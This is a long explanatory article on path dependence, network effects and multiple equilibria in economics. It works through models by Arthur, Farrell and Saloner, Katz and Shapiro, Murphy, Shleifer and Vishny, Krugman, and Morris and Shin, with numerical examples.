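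Arthur's formal model has two new technologies, A and B. People buy one of them when their old machine wears out. They cannot delay the purchase, and they keep what they buy. Experience with a technology leads to better versions of it, so each purchase makes that technology worth more to the next buyer. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, notes that network effects can have the same result. In Arthur's model, however, buyers get the version on sale that day and gain nothing from later purchases, so they don't need to guess what later buyers will do.

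Half the buyers are of type R, who prefer A when nobody has bought either technology, and half are of type S, who prefer B. If *nA* and *nB* are the numbers of past purchases, the payoffs are:

| | Buying A | Buying B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | *aR* + *r·nA* | *bR* + *r·nB* |
| Type S | *aS* + *s·nA* | *bS* + *s·nB* |

Here *aR* is greater than *bR*, and *bS* is greater than *aS*. A type S buyer chooses A anyway if *aS* + *s·nA* is greater than *bS* + *s·nB*, which means that

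*nA* − *nB* > (*bS* − *aS*)/*s*.

Type S buyers therefore switch to A when its lead exceeds the strength of their preference for B divided by how much each past purchase adds. Likewise, type R buyers switch to B when its lead exceeds (*aR* − *bR*)/*r*.

Suppose that each type of buyer values its preferred technology at 60 and the other at 41 before anyone has bought either, and that each purchase of a technology adds 2 to its value for later buyers. A lead of nine purchases adds only 18, which is less than the initial difference of 19. A lead of ten adds 20, so even buyers who prefer the other technology choose the leading one.

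### Why one technology must win

Arthur imagines an observer who knows all the payoffs but not the order in which people's machines will wear out. To this observer, each new buyer is equally likely to be type R or type S. A type R buyer raises A's lead by one and a type S buyer lowers it by one, so the lead follows a random walk. Once either technology is ten ahead, every new buyer chooses it and its lead keeps growing. This is lock-in, in which a technology persists because no user gains by switching alone.

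The race has to end because, whatever the lead, ten buyers in a row who prefer the leading technology would end it. The chance of such a run in any ten consecutive buyers is at least 1 in 1,024, so with an unlimited supply of buyers, the chance of never getting one is zero.

The average length of the race is also easy to find. Let *T*(*k*) be the average number of purchases still to come when A leads by *k*, and let *N* be the lead needed to win. One purchase takes place, and the lead then goes up or down by one with equal probability, so

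*T*(*k*) = 1 + ½*T*(*k* − 1) + ½*T*(*k* + 1).

*T* is zero at both barriers, and the solution is *T*(*k*) = *N*² − *k*². From an even start, the average is therefore *N*² purchases, or 100 when *N* is 10. Half of all races end within 76 purchases, but about one in ten lasts for more than 200. Because each toss is fair, A's chance of winning rises by the same amount with each step of its lead:

| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Average purchases left |
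|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 55% | 99 |
| 5 | 75% | 75 |
| 9 | 95% | 19 |

The barriers can be at different distances. If type S buyers had only half as strong a preference for B, A would need a lead of five while B still needed ten. A would then win two-thirds of the time, because its chance of winning is B's required lead divided by the sum of the two required leads.

Chance matters much less if one technology is more popular. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for unequal numbers of the two types of buyer. When either technology needs a lead of ten to lock in the market, A wins 88 percent of the time if 55 percent of buyers prefer it, and 98 percent of the time if 60 percent do. So small events decide the outcome mainly when the technologies are closely matched or the feedback is strong. If each purchase added 10 instead of 2 to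 a technology's value for later buyers, a lead of two would be enough, and a technology preferred by only 40 percent of buyers would win 31 percent of the time. In simulations in *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a dissertation on technology choice, stronger learning effects likewise led to earlier lock-in and made an inferior winner more likely.

### Order, prediction and small subsidies

Arthur names four properties of markets like this. They are unpredictable, inflexible, possibly inefficient, and dependent on the order of events.

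The order in which people buy matters even when the same people take part. In a market with ten buyers who prefer technology A and ten who prefer technology B, if those who prefer A come first, A gets a lead of ten and the others buy it too, so all 20 buyers end up with A. If those who prefer B come first, all 20 end up with B. If the two types alternate, each technology gets ten buyers.

Path dependence means that the outcome depends on events along the way and cannot be predicted from tastes and technology alone. Page distinguishes it from sensitivity to initial conditions, which appears in Rohlfs's telephone model, where the starting number of subscribers can determine where the network ends up. In Arthur's model, every race starts with no adopters for any of the competing technologies, so differences in outcome come from later events.

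Arthur calls a market predictable if an observer can forecast its shares with an error that shrinks to zero as purchases accumulate. The market is predictable if past purchases don't affect payoffs, because each type of buyer always buys its favourite and the shares approach one half. It is also predictable if each purchase makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric power uses up the best dam sites, because buyers then turn to whichever technology is behind. When payoffs rise with use, the observer knows that one technology will take the whole market but not which one.

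Inflexibility means that small changes in payoffs have no effect after lock-in. Suppose B leads by 100. Even buyers who naturally prefer A now gain 181 more from B, so a subsidy of 4 for each purchase of A would not change their choice. With the same subsidy at the start, A would have needed a lead of eight to win and B a lead of twelve, raising A's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. Arthur concludes that a government with a clear favourite should act early. Late intervention has to be very large, and may then drive out the technology that was winning.

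### A better technology that never gets started

The outcome can be inefficient even when chance plays no role. Arthur shows this with a case in which all buyers are alike but the two technologies improve at different rates. Suppose A is worth 50 to the first buyer and gains 1 with each purchase, while B is worth 40 and gains 2. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody buys B. The 101st buyer gets 150, but would have got 240 if everyone had bought B.

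The first ten buyers really are better off when everyone buys A, so this is not a coordination failure as defined earlier. Discussion among them would not make B a good purchase. Later buyers would have to compensate them, though the sums could be small. Payments of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 would persuade the first five people to buy B, after which it would be at least as good as A for everyone else. But the people who would gain most have not arrived yet, and perhaps nobody knows which technology will improve faster. Arthur considers giving pioneers a right to payment from later users, but finds that latecomers can easily avoid a narrow right and that a broad one discourages others from exploring the same technology.

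Arthur's argument also casts doubt on the common practice of explaining a technology's success by its present superiority, which may be a result of that success. Engineers have spent a century improving petrol engines, so the advantage of petrol cars over steam cars today may not explain why they won. Arthur thinks that petrol gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the time, and that a fully developed steam car might have been preferable. This is hard to check because nobody developed steam cars to the same degree. The much-debated histories of the typewriter keyboard, the video recorder and the railway gauge raise the same difficulty.

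Path dependence does not by itself imply a loss. An island where everyone drives on the left is no worse off for not driving on the right. In other cases people make the best choice they can with the information they have, and a better alternative becomes apparent only later. A loss is avoidable only if someone could have identified a better path at the time and got people onto it at a reasonable cost. Arthur's model shows how the first two situations can arise, but showing that a loss was avoidable requires further evidence.

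### The weight of existing users

Arthur's technologies start on an equal footing, but more often a new technology arrives when an older one already has many users, known as its installed base. Farrell and Saloner examine this situation in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986). In their main model, existing users cannot switch, and new users arrive steadily and choose between two incompatible technologies. Unlike Arthur's buyers, these new users benefit from later adopters and take this into account when choosing.

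Lai (2009) works through a version with simple formulas in *Notes on "Installed Base and Compatibility"*. Suppose a thousand new users arrive each year. The old technology is worth *a* a year to each user, plus *b* for every thousand users it has. The new one is worth *c* a year, plus *d* per thousand of its own users. Let *r* be the interest rate and *M* the number of existing users in thousands.

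The first newcomer to choose the new technology gets *c*/*r* + *d*/*r*² over time if all later arrivals do the same. Being the last person to join the old technology is worth (*a* + *bM*)/*r*. So a move to the new technology is an equilibrium only if

*c* + *d*/*r* ≥ *a* + *bM*.

Staying with the old technology is an equilibrium if a newcomer who expects everyone else to stay would not want to move alone:

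*a* + *bM* + *b*/*r* ≥ *c*.

Two examples show how the installed base can lead to opposite mistakes. In both, the old technology is worth £50 a year plus £1 per thousand users, and the interest rate is 10 percent.

| | Slow starter | Quick starter |
|---|---|---|
| Existing users of the old technology | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Yearly value of the new technology with no other users | £15 | £85 |
| Extra yearly value per thousand users | £4 | £1 |
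| What newcomers choose | Old | New |
| Effect of a move on newcomers | +£1.5m | +£1.5m |
| Effect of a move on existing users | −£1.0m | −£2.0m |
| Total effect of a move | +£0.5m | −£0.5m |

The first newcomer would get £550 in present value from the slow starter, even if everyone who came later chose it too. The old technology offers at least £600, so the newcomer joins that, and so does everyone after. If newcomers had moved, those in the first five years would have lost, but later arrivals would have gained more than all the losers lost. This is excess inertia, the failure to move to a new technology although users together would gain from moving. It occurs even though everyone looks ahead correctly, because the early movers would bear most of the loss from being on a small network and nobody compensates them.

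With the quick starter, newcomers adopt the new technology even if they expect nobody to follow, because it is worth £850 to them without followers and the old one is worth at most £800. The old network then stops growing, and its 20,000 users each lose £100 of future benefits from new members. Their total loss is greater than the newcomers' gain, a result Farrell and Saloner call excess momentum. An industry with a large installed base can therefore change too quickly as well as too slowly. The base keeps some newcomers on the old technology, but a larger base also leaves more people stranded when newcomers move.

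Neither mistake is a coordination failure in the strict sense, because correcting either would leave somebody worse off without compensation.

Farrell and Saloner also study two existing users who can switch only at random opportunities. Suppose each gets one opportunity a year on average, and interest is again 10 percent. Compared with when both stay on the old technology, each user gains 10 a year if both are on the new one, loses 12 a year if alone on the new one, and loses 2 a year if alone on the old one. Going first then has a present value of 80, while letting the other go first and following at the next opportunity has a present value of 81. Each would go first if the other never would, but each prefers to go second, so both may let opportunities pass. Lai's notes call this the penguin effect.

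### When early history matters less

Arthur's conclusion that one technology must take the whole market depends on payoffs that keep rising. If only the first eight purchases of a technology each add 2 to its payoff, the gain from other people's purchases can never exceed 16. This is less than the preference of 19, so no lead can make anyone switch, and the two technologies share the market. Arthur acknowledges this possibility. His conclusion also depends on a large number of buyers. With only 50, about two thirds of the races in the main example would end without lock-in.

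Neither Arthur's technologies nor those in Farrell and Saloner's basic model have an owner who could sell at a loss to attract early users. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, point out that competition between such owners can cancel an early advantage, and Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) find that firms' strategic choices can prevent any of them from becoming dominant if network effects are not too strong. An owner can also make an early advantage last. Farrell and Saloner show that a temporary price cut on the old technology can keep a new one out permanently, because by the time the price rises again the installed base is too large to overcome.

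Arthur's 1989 article finds that when buyers benefit from later purchases and try to predict them, rational expectations, meaning beliefs that correctly describe how the market behaves, can make lock-in more likely. In the earlier example, someone who prefers B but sees A ahead by five knows that A will probably win and have most of the future users, which is another reason to buy A now. People who prefer B therefore start buying A when its lead is smaller, which makes A even more likely to win.

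Looking ahead can also prevent a bad outcome. Suppose two people choose in turn, and both would be better off if both chose the new technology. The first chooses it, knowing the second will follow. Farrell and Klemperer note that, if one trusts long chains of reasoning, the same argument applied backwards from the last person in a long queue rules out any outcome that is worse for everyone than some other equilibrium. Even then, if people's tastes differ, those who choose early have too much influence over what everyone else uses.

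Lock-in can disappear if conditions keep changing. *Technology adoption in an OLG model with forward-looking agents* (2011) studies successive generations of users who consider both present and expected future users. When payoffs also vary at random, no technology stays dominant in the long run. Arthur's permanent winner therefore depends partly on the assumption that payoffs change only with the number of past purchases.

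When people care about what others will do later, the past may not be enough to determine the outcome. If the slow starter had arrived when the old technology had 5,000 users or fewer, newcomers with the same history behind them could all have moved or all have stayed, and either would have been an equilibrium. Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, observes that much of the literature presumes that history determines the outcome in such cases, and contrasts this with the view that self-fulfilling prophecy determines it.

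## The view that expectations decide

A town may have no telephones today only because nobody expects anyone else to get one. If people expected others to get telephones, the town could have a thriving network with the same history, costs and tastes. On this view, the past matters mainly because it influences what people expect one another to do.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Rohlfs's subscribers could base their decision on the network's current size, but buyers of a durable machine have to guess how many others will own one later. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, build their model around this guess. Buyers form an expectation of each network's size, firms then choose how much to sell, and buyers pay according to the size they expected. An outcome is an equilibrium only if the expected size equals the actual size, a condition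 Katz and Shapiro call fulfilled expectations. They do not specify how buyers form their expectations.

Several network sizes can meet the condition. In the telephone example at a price of 0.16, if everyone expects a share *f* of the population to subscribe, the share that subscribes is 1 − 0.16/*f*. A forecast of 50 percent is wrong, because 68 percent then subscribe. Forecasts of zero, 20 and 80 percent are all correct. If everyone in a town without telephones had to decide on the same day whether to subscribe, and expected 80 percent to do so, the network would go straight from zero to 80 percent.

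Amir and Lazzati imagine a market maker who announces an expected size and cares only about being accurate. In the telephone example, the market maker could announce any of the three sizes and be right. Amir and Lazzati also consider people who use each round's sales as their forecast for the next. These forecasts rise or fall just as the number of subscribers did in Rohlfs's model. The participation threshold is still 20 percent, but it now applies to people's initial beliefs, and the number who already subscribe has no effect.

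Katz and Shapiro mostly used the condition to study competition between brands. Suppose two firms sell incompatible machines that cost nothing to make. If the machines had no network effect, 12 − *p* thousand people would buy one at a price of *p* pounds. A network of *y* thousand users adds 5√*y* pounds to what each person would pay. Each firm takes the buyers' forecast and its rival's sales as given, and in their model this leads an active firm to a price in pounds equal to its sales in thousands. Three of the equilibria are:

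| What buyers expect | Firm 1's sales | Firm 2's sales | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal networks | 9,000 | 9,000 | £9 |
| Only firm 1 will have users | 16,000 | 0 | £16 |
| Only firm 2 will have users | 0 | 16,000 | £16 |

If buyers expect firm 2 to have no users, they value its machine only for what it can do without a network. Firm 1's 16,000 customers already include everyone who would want a machine on those terms, so firm 2 sells nothing even at a price of zero. The two firms have the same product, the same costs and no past. The winner wins only because buyers expected it to. (There are also two lopsided equilibria, in which one firm sells about 15,100 machines and the other about 1,200.)

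None of these outcomes is Pareto-superior to another. Buyers as a group gain more from two firms, because a single firm charges more, but the single firm prefers to have no competitor.

Expectations matter less if the machines are compatible. Buyers then don't need to guess which brand will win, and Katz and Shapiro prove that only one equilibrium remains, with total sales of about 24,500 in this example. That result relies on some people wanting the machine even if nobody else had one. A telephone is useless to its only owner, so a telephone network can have several equilibria even if all the companies connect their customers to one another.

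### A shoe factory and its customers

Industrialisation can also be seen as the creation of many markets at once. Rosenstein-Rodan's *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe* (1943) gave the example of a shoe factory in a poor region. Its workers spend only a small part of their wages on shoes, so they cannot be its main customers, and other people nearby may be too poor to buy many. But if many factories, each making different goods, opened together, their workers could buy from one another. Every factory might then be profitable, although none would be if it opened alone.

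Economists often describe this article as the birth certificate of development economics, according to Alacevich (2019). The World Bank economist Karla Hoff restates its argument in modern terms as a coordination failure. But when Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) formalized the argument in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, they found that demand spreading from one industry to another is not enough by itself to produce two equilibria.

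In their basic model, people spend the same amount on each of many goods, and there are 10 units of labour for each good. Anyone can make one unit of a good by hand with one unit of labour, so the wage and the price are both 1. For each good, one firm can also build a factory. This takes a fixed amount of labour, and then each further unit of labour makes two units of the good instead of one. Competition from hand production keeps the factory's price at 1.

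Suppose building a factory takes 6 units of labour, and using it to make the 10 goods that people buy takes 5 more. The first factory then uses 11 units of labour to replace 10, so it loses 1. Its owners have 1 less to spend, which shrinks the market for the next factory. If every sector built a factory, income per sector would fall from 10 to 8 and each factory would lose 2.

If a factory took only 4 units to build, the first one would earn a profit of 1. Its owners would spend the profit, which would make other factories even more profitable. A factory helps the others only if it makes money itself, so both cases have only one equilibrium, and expectations don't affect the outcome.

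### Why higher wages change the result

Murphy and colleagues then assume that people dislike factory work and will do it only for higher pay. Under this assumption, a factory's own profit no longer determines its effect on everyone else's sales. Suppose the factory wage is 1.5 and a factory takes 2 units of labour to build. The table compares this case with the one above, in which the wage was 1 and the fixed cost was 6.

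| Sectors with factories | Income, equal wages | Profit per factory, equal wages | Income, wage premium | Profit per factory, wage premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (profit is for the first to build) | 10 | −1 | 10 | −0.5 |
| Half | 9.3 | −1.3 | 12 | 0 |
| All | 8 | −2 | 16 | 1 |

With the premium, the first factory employs 7 units of labour, 2 to build it and 5 to make 10 goods. It pays 10.5 in wages and takes in 10, so it loses 0.5. But its workers earn 3.5 more than they would by hand, and the 3 units of labour it frees make other goods at the old wage. Total income therefore rises by 3 despite the factory's loss. Most of the extra spending goes to other sectors, bringing factories there closer to profit.

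If every sector builds a factory, each uses 2 units of labour to build it and the other 8 to make 16 goods. Wages come to 15, which leaves a profit of 1. It is therefore an equilibrium for every sector to build a factory, and also for none to build one. The participation threshold is half of all sectors, and a firm's decision depends on whether it expects the others to pass it.

The industrial equilibrium is Pareto-superior, but people gain less than the rise in their income. Income rises by 60 percent, or 6 units per sector, and 5 of those units only make up for the unpleasantness of factory work. The real gain is the remaining unit of profit, which people receive because they own the firms in this model.

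With these wages and this productivity, expectations can decide the outcome only if a factory takes between about 1.67 and 2.5 units of labour to build, because both equilibria exist only in that range. If it takes less, the first factory is profitable whatever the other sectors do, and if it takes more, factories lose money even when every sector has one. Without the wage premium, both limits are 5, so there is no range in which expectations can decide.

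### Optimism and railways

A delay between the cost of a factory and its benefits can have the same effect as a wage premium. Suppose everyone earns the ordinary wage, and a factory costs 6 this year and doubles productivity next year. If income next year is 10, a factory will earn 5, which doesn't cover its cost. If every sector builds one, income next year will be 20 and each factory will earn 10. Even if 1 next year is worth only 0.9 now, those earnings are worth 9 today, which is more than the factory cost. This example assumes that people will postpone spending without a higher interest rate. If they won't, interest rates rise as everyone invests, and the equilibrium in which every sector builds a factory may disappear.

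Murphy and colleagues connect this version to John Sawyer's 1954 account of American business in the nineteenth century. Sawyer thought that entrepreneurs invested far more than a cold calculation would have justified, and that the growth they had counted on arrived because so many of them made the same mistake. He called this an "economics of euphoria". Murphy and colleagues point out that the optimists need not have been irrational, since a forecast of high investment is correct if everyone acts on it. The history is weak evidence for their model, though, because entrepreneurs in a country with excellent prospects would also have been optimistic and turned out to be right.

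A factory that can sell abroad does not depend on spending by workers at other local factories. Murphy and colleagues answer this objection with figures on economies that grew rapidly between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. In economies with more than 20 million people, domestic demand accounted for 72 to 74 percent of the growth in industrial output. Even in South Korea, known for its exports, it accounted for 53 percent between 1955 and 1973. These figures show where factories sold their goods, but not whether they could have sold more abroad if demand at home had been weaker. The objection does not apply to railways. A railway has large fixed costs, so each factory that uses it helps to pay for a service that other factories need, wherever they sell their goods.

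### When optimism can overcome history

The factory model compares two states of an economy but does not show how the economy could get from one to the other. In his 1991 article on history and expectations, Krugman studied the move itself. In his model, workers choose between two sectors. Pay in the old sector is fixed, while pay in the new one rises with the share of workers there. Moving costs more when many people move at once, so the change takes time.

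Let *x* be the share of workers in the new sector and *x\** the share at which pay in the two sectors is equal. Let *q* be the value today of being in the new sector instead of the old one, counting all future differences in pay. Workers move at a speed proportional to *q*:

d*x*/d*t* = *gq*.

The value *q* changes like the price of any asset that pays an income:

d*q*/d*t* = *rq* − *b*(*x* − *x\**).

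*r* is the interest rate, *g* measures how quickly workers respond to a gain, and *b* measures how strongly each worker's arrival raises the others' pay. Because *q* includes future pay, workers may move to the new sector while it still pays less than the old one.

Together, the two equations have solutions that grow at a rate *λ*, where

*λ*² − *rλ* + *bg* = 0.

If *r*² is greater than 4*bg*, both values of *λ* are ordinary numbers, and the equilibrium paths lead directly away from *x\**. An economy that starts below *x\** ends up with everyone in the old sector, and one that starts above it ends up with everyone in the new one. History decides. Expectations can override it only if

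*r*² < 4*bg*.

The paths then spiral outwards around *x\**, so from some starting points one path leads to the old sector and another to the new. Workers will be right if they all expect the new sector to win and move into it, and they will also be right if they all expect it to fail and stay away.

Suppose the new sector's yearly pay rises by £100 for each extra percentage point of the workforce, and a lifetime gain of £10,000 persuades 0.25 percent of the workforce to move each year. Then 4*bg* is 0.01, and expectations can matter only if the interest rate is below 10 percent. If workers moved a quarter as fast, the limit would be 5 percent. Early movers accept lower pay in return for higher pay later, so the later gain must be large and arrive soon, and discounting must not remove most of its value. Even when the condition holds, history still determines the outcome if the economy starts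 too far from *x\**.

Kiminori Matsuyama reached a similar conclusion in *Increasing Returns, Industrialization, and Indeterminacy of Equilibrium*, also published in 1991. In the model, people choose between farming and manufacturing once, when they start work, so the economy changes only as new generations replace old ones. The initial position again determines the outcome if people discount the future heavily, but shared optimism or pessimism can change it if they discount the future only lightly.

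Adserà and Ray (1998), in *History and Coordination Failure*, object that both models assume pay responds as soon as workers arrive. If it does, everyone can move on the same day without accepting low pay even briefly. But suppose a new town would pay £1,000 a year less than the old one for two years, and £3,000 a year more after that. Anyone who waited two years while others moved would avoid losing £2,000. If everyone waits, the town stays empty and its pay never rises.

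Adserà and Ray prove that with any such lag, however short, history decides no matter how little people discount the future, unless moving later costs more. In the example, people would go early if they expected the cost of moving to rise by more than £2,000 while they waited. Costs may rise like this in a fast-growing city where late arrivals struggle to find housing, but the first settlers in the American West probably faced much higher costs than people who came later by train. New technologies also often become cheaper as they spread, which gives buyers another reason to wait.

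This considerably narrows the case for expectations. Even people who are patient and confident that others will follow need a reason to act now instead of after the others. Random changes in conditions that affect everyone may reduce the role of expectations further by leaving only one equilibrium. The economist Nicolas Crouzet makes this point in a discussion of *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption*, by Fernando Alvarez and colleagues. The model in that paper has no such shared shocks and has several equilibria.

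### Whether pessimism survives when people move in turn

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner had already raised a more basic objection in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). Suppose ten firms use an old technology, and all of them know that every firm would be better off if all ten switched to a new one. They decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier firms did. As in the queue of buyers described earlier, reasoning back from the last firm shows that the first will switch because it knows the rest will follow, so pessimism about whether others will switch cannot keep these firms on the old technology.

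In a footnote, Murphy and colleagues reply that a model with several equilibria better captures the essential facts of industrialisation. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a factory takes years to build, and its owners have to commit most of the money before they can see whether other factories will succeed. The owners of different factories are therefore, in effect, deciding almost simultaneously, even if they start building on different dates.

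Farrell and Saloner's result also depends on firms knowing what the others want. Suppose only two firms use the old technology, and each has two opportunities to switch. If both switch, each firm's gain compared with both staying is between −10 and 10. All values are equally likely, and each firm knows only its own gain. A firm that ends up using either technology alone loses 4.

If one firm switches at the first opportunity, the other will follow unless its own gain is below −4, which has a probability of 30 percent. Going first therefore carries an expected loss of 1.2. A firm that waits avoids that risk but switches only if the other goes first. In equilibrium, a firm goes first if its gain is above 2, which has a probability of 40 percent. A firm with a gain of 1.5 can expect 0.3 from going first and 0.6 from waiting, so it waits. If both firms have a gain of 1.5, neither ever switches.

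This is a real coordination failure, but in the example it affects only one in 25 of the pairs in which both firms would gain. It is also easy to fix. Farrell and Saloner found that when both firms would gain, telling each other that they want to switch solves the problem, although such communication can make switching less likely when the firms disagree.

Self-fulfilling pessimism is therefore most plausible when people have to commit before they can see what others do. It may also survive when many people decide in turn, as in a town of 100,000, because the first person has to trust the reasoning of everyone who follows. If people hold back even though they can watch one another and respond, the reason is more likely that they are unsure what others want or would rather let someone else go first.

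Some people may not need to form any expectation. In the example with two firms, a firm with a gain above 4 would switch even if it were certain to be alone, and the other firm would then usually follow. Pessimism can last only until such a firm gets the chance to switch.

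## The view that payoffs decide and multiple equilibria are fragile

A firm that would switch even on its own can start a chain of switching. In the 1990s, several economists found that just the possibility of someone acting alone can have the same effect. If people have slightly different information, conditions keep changing, or people occasionally choose at random, a model with two stable equilibria often predicts only one of them. Which one depends mainly on the payoffs, so early history and optimism matter much less.

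### Slightly different estimates of the cost

Suppose joining a network is worth 10 times the share of people who join, and everyone pays the same cost. If everyone knows the cost and it is between 0 and 10, there is one equilibrium in which everyone joins and another in which nobody does. The participation threshold is 40 percent at a cost of 4 and 60 percent at a cost of 6. At a cost above 10, nobody would join even a full network. At a cost below 0, perhaps because a seller pays people to sign up, everyone would join even an empty one. Ranges like these, in which one action is best whatever others do, are called dominance regions.

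When each person has only a private estimate of the cost, with a small random error, economists call the situation a global game, because people consider a range of possible situations and each has slightly different information about which one they are in. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed that when two players each have two possible actions and the errors are very small, step-by-step reasoning leaves only one outcome. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, give a version for large populations.

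The reasoning starts from the dominance regions. Suppose the gap between two people's estimates has a standard deviation of 1. Nobody with an estimate above 10 joins. Someone with an estimate of 9.5 then expects at most 69 percent of people to join, which makes the network worth at most 6.9, so this person stays out too, as does everyone else with an estimate above 8.8. If nobody above 8.8 joins, people above 8.0 also stay out, then people above 7.4, then 6.9, and this upper limit keeps falling towards 5. Similarly, everyone with an estimate below 0 joins, so people below 1.2 join, then people below 2.0, and this lower limit rises towards 5.

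People therefore join if they estimate the cost to be below 5 and stay out if they estimate it to be above 5. Smaller errors require more steps of reasoning but lead to the same cutoff. If the errors are tiny, nearly everyone joins at a cost of 4. At a cost of 6, nearly everyone stays out, although each person would gain 4 if they all joined. The private estimates have removed the better equilibrium, so this is not a coordination failure in the strict sense. Morris and Shin stress that a unique outcome can still be a bad one. Here it is efficient for everyone to join at any cost below 10, but people join only below 5.

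The cutoff is 5 because people can infer almost nothing from their own estimate about how it ranks among everyone else's. Someone at the cutoff could have the lowest estimate in town, the highest, or any in between. If people with lower estimates join, that person sees every participation share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, so the average share is one half. Morris and Shin point out that people could reach the same decision more simply, by estimating the cost, treating every share as equally likely, and choosing what is best on average. Someone with an estimate of 2 actually expects nearly everyone to join, but the simple rule still gives the right choice.

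The argument needs a dominance region at each end, which limits its application to pure networks because nobody would join an empty one unless they were paid to or the equipment had another use. If everyone is certain that neither condition will ever hold, reasoning down from 10 still rules out joining at costs above 5, but nothing rules out staying away at costs below 5, so pessimism can keep the network empty at any positive cost.

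### Risk dominance

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already proposed risk dominance as a way to choose between two equilibria. In a symmetric choice between two people, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its action is better for someone who thinks the other person is equally likely to do either thing. If a network is worth 10 to each of two people when both join, joining is worth 5 on average, so it is risk dominant at a cost of 4 but not at a cost of 6. For the two telephone users described earlier, having a telephone is risk dominant, since each gains 2 if the other has one and loses only 1 otherwise. Van Damme and Carlsson showed that small private errors lead people to the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if the other one is Pareto-superior.

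With many people, the test averages the network's value over all possible participation shares, so the value of a half-empty network matters as well as the value of a full one. Suppose a network is worth 10 if at least 80 percent of people join and nothing otherwise. It is worth as much when full as the network in the first example, but a person who thinks every share is equally likely sees only a 20 percent chance that enough people will join. People therefore join only if the cost is below 2.

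A single prediction also lets us calculate how changing the terms would affect behaviour. Morris and Shin apply this to lenders deciding whether to leave their money in a project. Suppose a project can survive if up to 40 percent of its lenders withdraw, and lenders who withdraw recover 30 percent of the promised repayment from collateral. A lender who thinks every share of withdrawals is equally likely gives the project a 40 percent chance of success, so staying is better. If the collateral were worth 50 percent, withdrawing would be better, and the project would fail. More collateral protects lenders when a project fails but also makes failure more common. In Morris and Shin's numerical example, adding collateral lowers the value of the debt when there is little collateral and raises it when there is already a lot.

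People might avoid the bad outcome by talking to one another. Morris and Shin discuss a two-person version in which each person can announce an estimate before choosing whether to join. If someone who stays out doesn't benefit when the other joins, they can both tell the truth and join whenever both would gain. But if someone who stays out does benefit, each has a reason to encourage the other whether or not they join themselves, so their announcements are no longer fully believable.

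### When everyone sees the same news

Public information can bring back several equilibria, because everyone knows the others have seen it too. Morris and Shin calculate how accurate private information must be to prevent this. Suppose a public forecast of the cost in the first example has an error with a standard deviation of 1. A single equilibrium is then guaranteed only if the errors in private estimates have a standard deviation below about 0.34. If the standard deviation of the public forecast's error halves, this limit falls to about a quarter of its previous level, or 0.09.

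Suppose instead that the public forecast is 5 and each private estimate is no more accurate than the forecast. Then in one equilibrium people join at almost any expected cost below 10, and in another they join only if they expect the cost to be close to zero.

This is a serious problem for applications to markets. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris, Shin and Yildiz, 2016) reports the objection that people's interactions create public information, most importantly through market prices. For example, a new exchange may publish its prices and trading volume every day for everyone deciding whether to trade there to see. Private information much more accurate than this may be rare. Any defence of a unique equilibrium in such markets therefore needs an argument that still works when everyone has the same information.

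### The price of oil

Frankel and Pauzner (2000) provide one in *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings*. In their simplified version of Matsuyama's model, workers choose between cottage production, where pay is fixed, and manufacturing, where pay rises as more workers join. Each worker gets a chance to switch only at random times. Everyone knows the current size of each sector and the price of oil, which manufacturing uses heavily. But the price keeps changing at random, so nobody knows what it will be when other workers get their next chance to switch.

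Suppose cottage production is best above $1,000 a barrel, whatever other workers do. If the price were fixed at $999, everyone could stay in manufacturing forever. But if the price moves, it could easily pass $1,000 before a worker's next chance to switch, and others would then leave manufacturing. A worker choosing at $999 therefore chooses cottage production. A worker at $998 knows this and does the same, and the argument continues downwards. If manufacturing is best below $1 whatever others do, the same reasoning works upwards, so workers choose manufacturing at $1.01, then at $1.02, and so on.

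Frankel and Pauzner prove that these two chains of reasoning meet, leaving no gap in which expectations could still decide the outcome. For each size of the manufacturing sector, they take the highest oil price at which the upward reasoning shows that workers will choose manufacturing, and these prices form a line. They then place a copy of the line at prices so high that everyone along it chooses cottage production, and lower the copy as far as the downward reasoning allows.

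If the copy gets stuck $5 above the original, there must be a point on it at which a worker is indifferent between the sectors, since otherwise it could move further down. A second worker, on the original line where manufacturing is the same size and oil is $5 cheaper, is also indifferent. Both expect the same random changes in the oil price. Because the two lines have the same shape, any series of price changes would also send the same numbers of other workers into each sector. The two workers therefore face the same future, except that oil is always $5 more expensive for the first. This makes manufacturing less attractive to the first worker, so they cannot both be indifferent, and there can be no gap between the lines.

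A single line then divides the conditions in which workers choose manufacturing from those in which they choose cottage production. In Frankel and Pauzner's illustration, everyone chooses manufacturing at prices below $10 and cottage production at prices above $50. Between those prices, the choice depends on how many people already work in each sector, so history still matters, but a change of mood alone has no effect.

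The result holds however small the price changes are, if they meet three conditions. They must be able to move the price into both dominance regions eventually. They must come often, since otherwise a sector could shrink a long way before the next change. And they must last for a while, so that a price close to $1,000 today makes a price above $1,000 more likely soon. The result still holds with occasional large jumps if small changes continue between them.

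Prices often drift back towards a normal level, but Frankel and Pauzner's main proof does not allow for this. Frankel and Burdzy (2005), in *Shocks and Business Cycles*, extend the proof to seasonal changes and to a pull towards normal that fades over time. If the pull never fades, several equilibria remain possible, but they found very few such cases in a computer search.

Frankel and Burdzy also question whether large numbers of people could coordinate on an irrelevant signal. People would have countless signals to choose from, such as the temperature in Mongolia, and many ways to interpret each one. Frankel and Burdzy found no direct evidence that firms or workers base their plans on such signals. Financial markets may be an exception, since about a third of investors surveyed after the 1987 stock market crash said that prices falling below a long-term trend line had influenced them.

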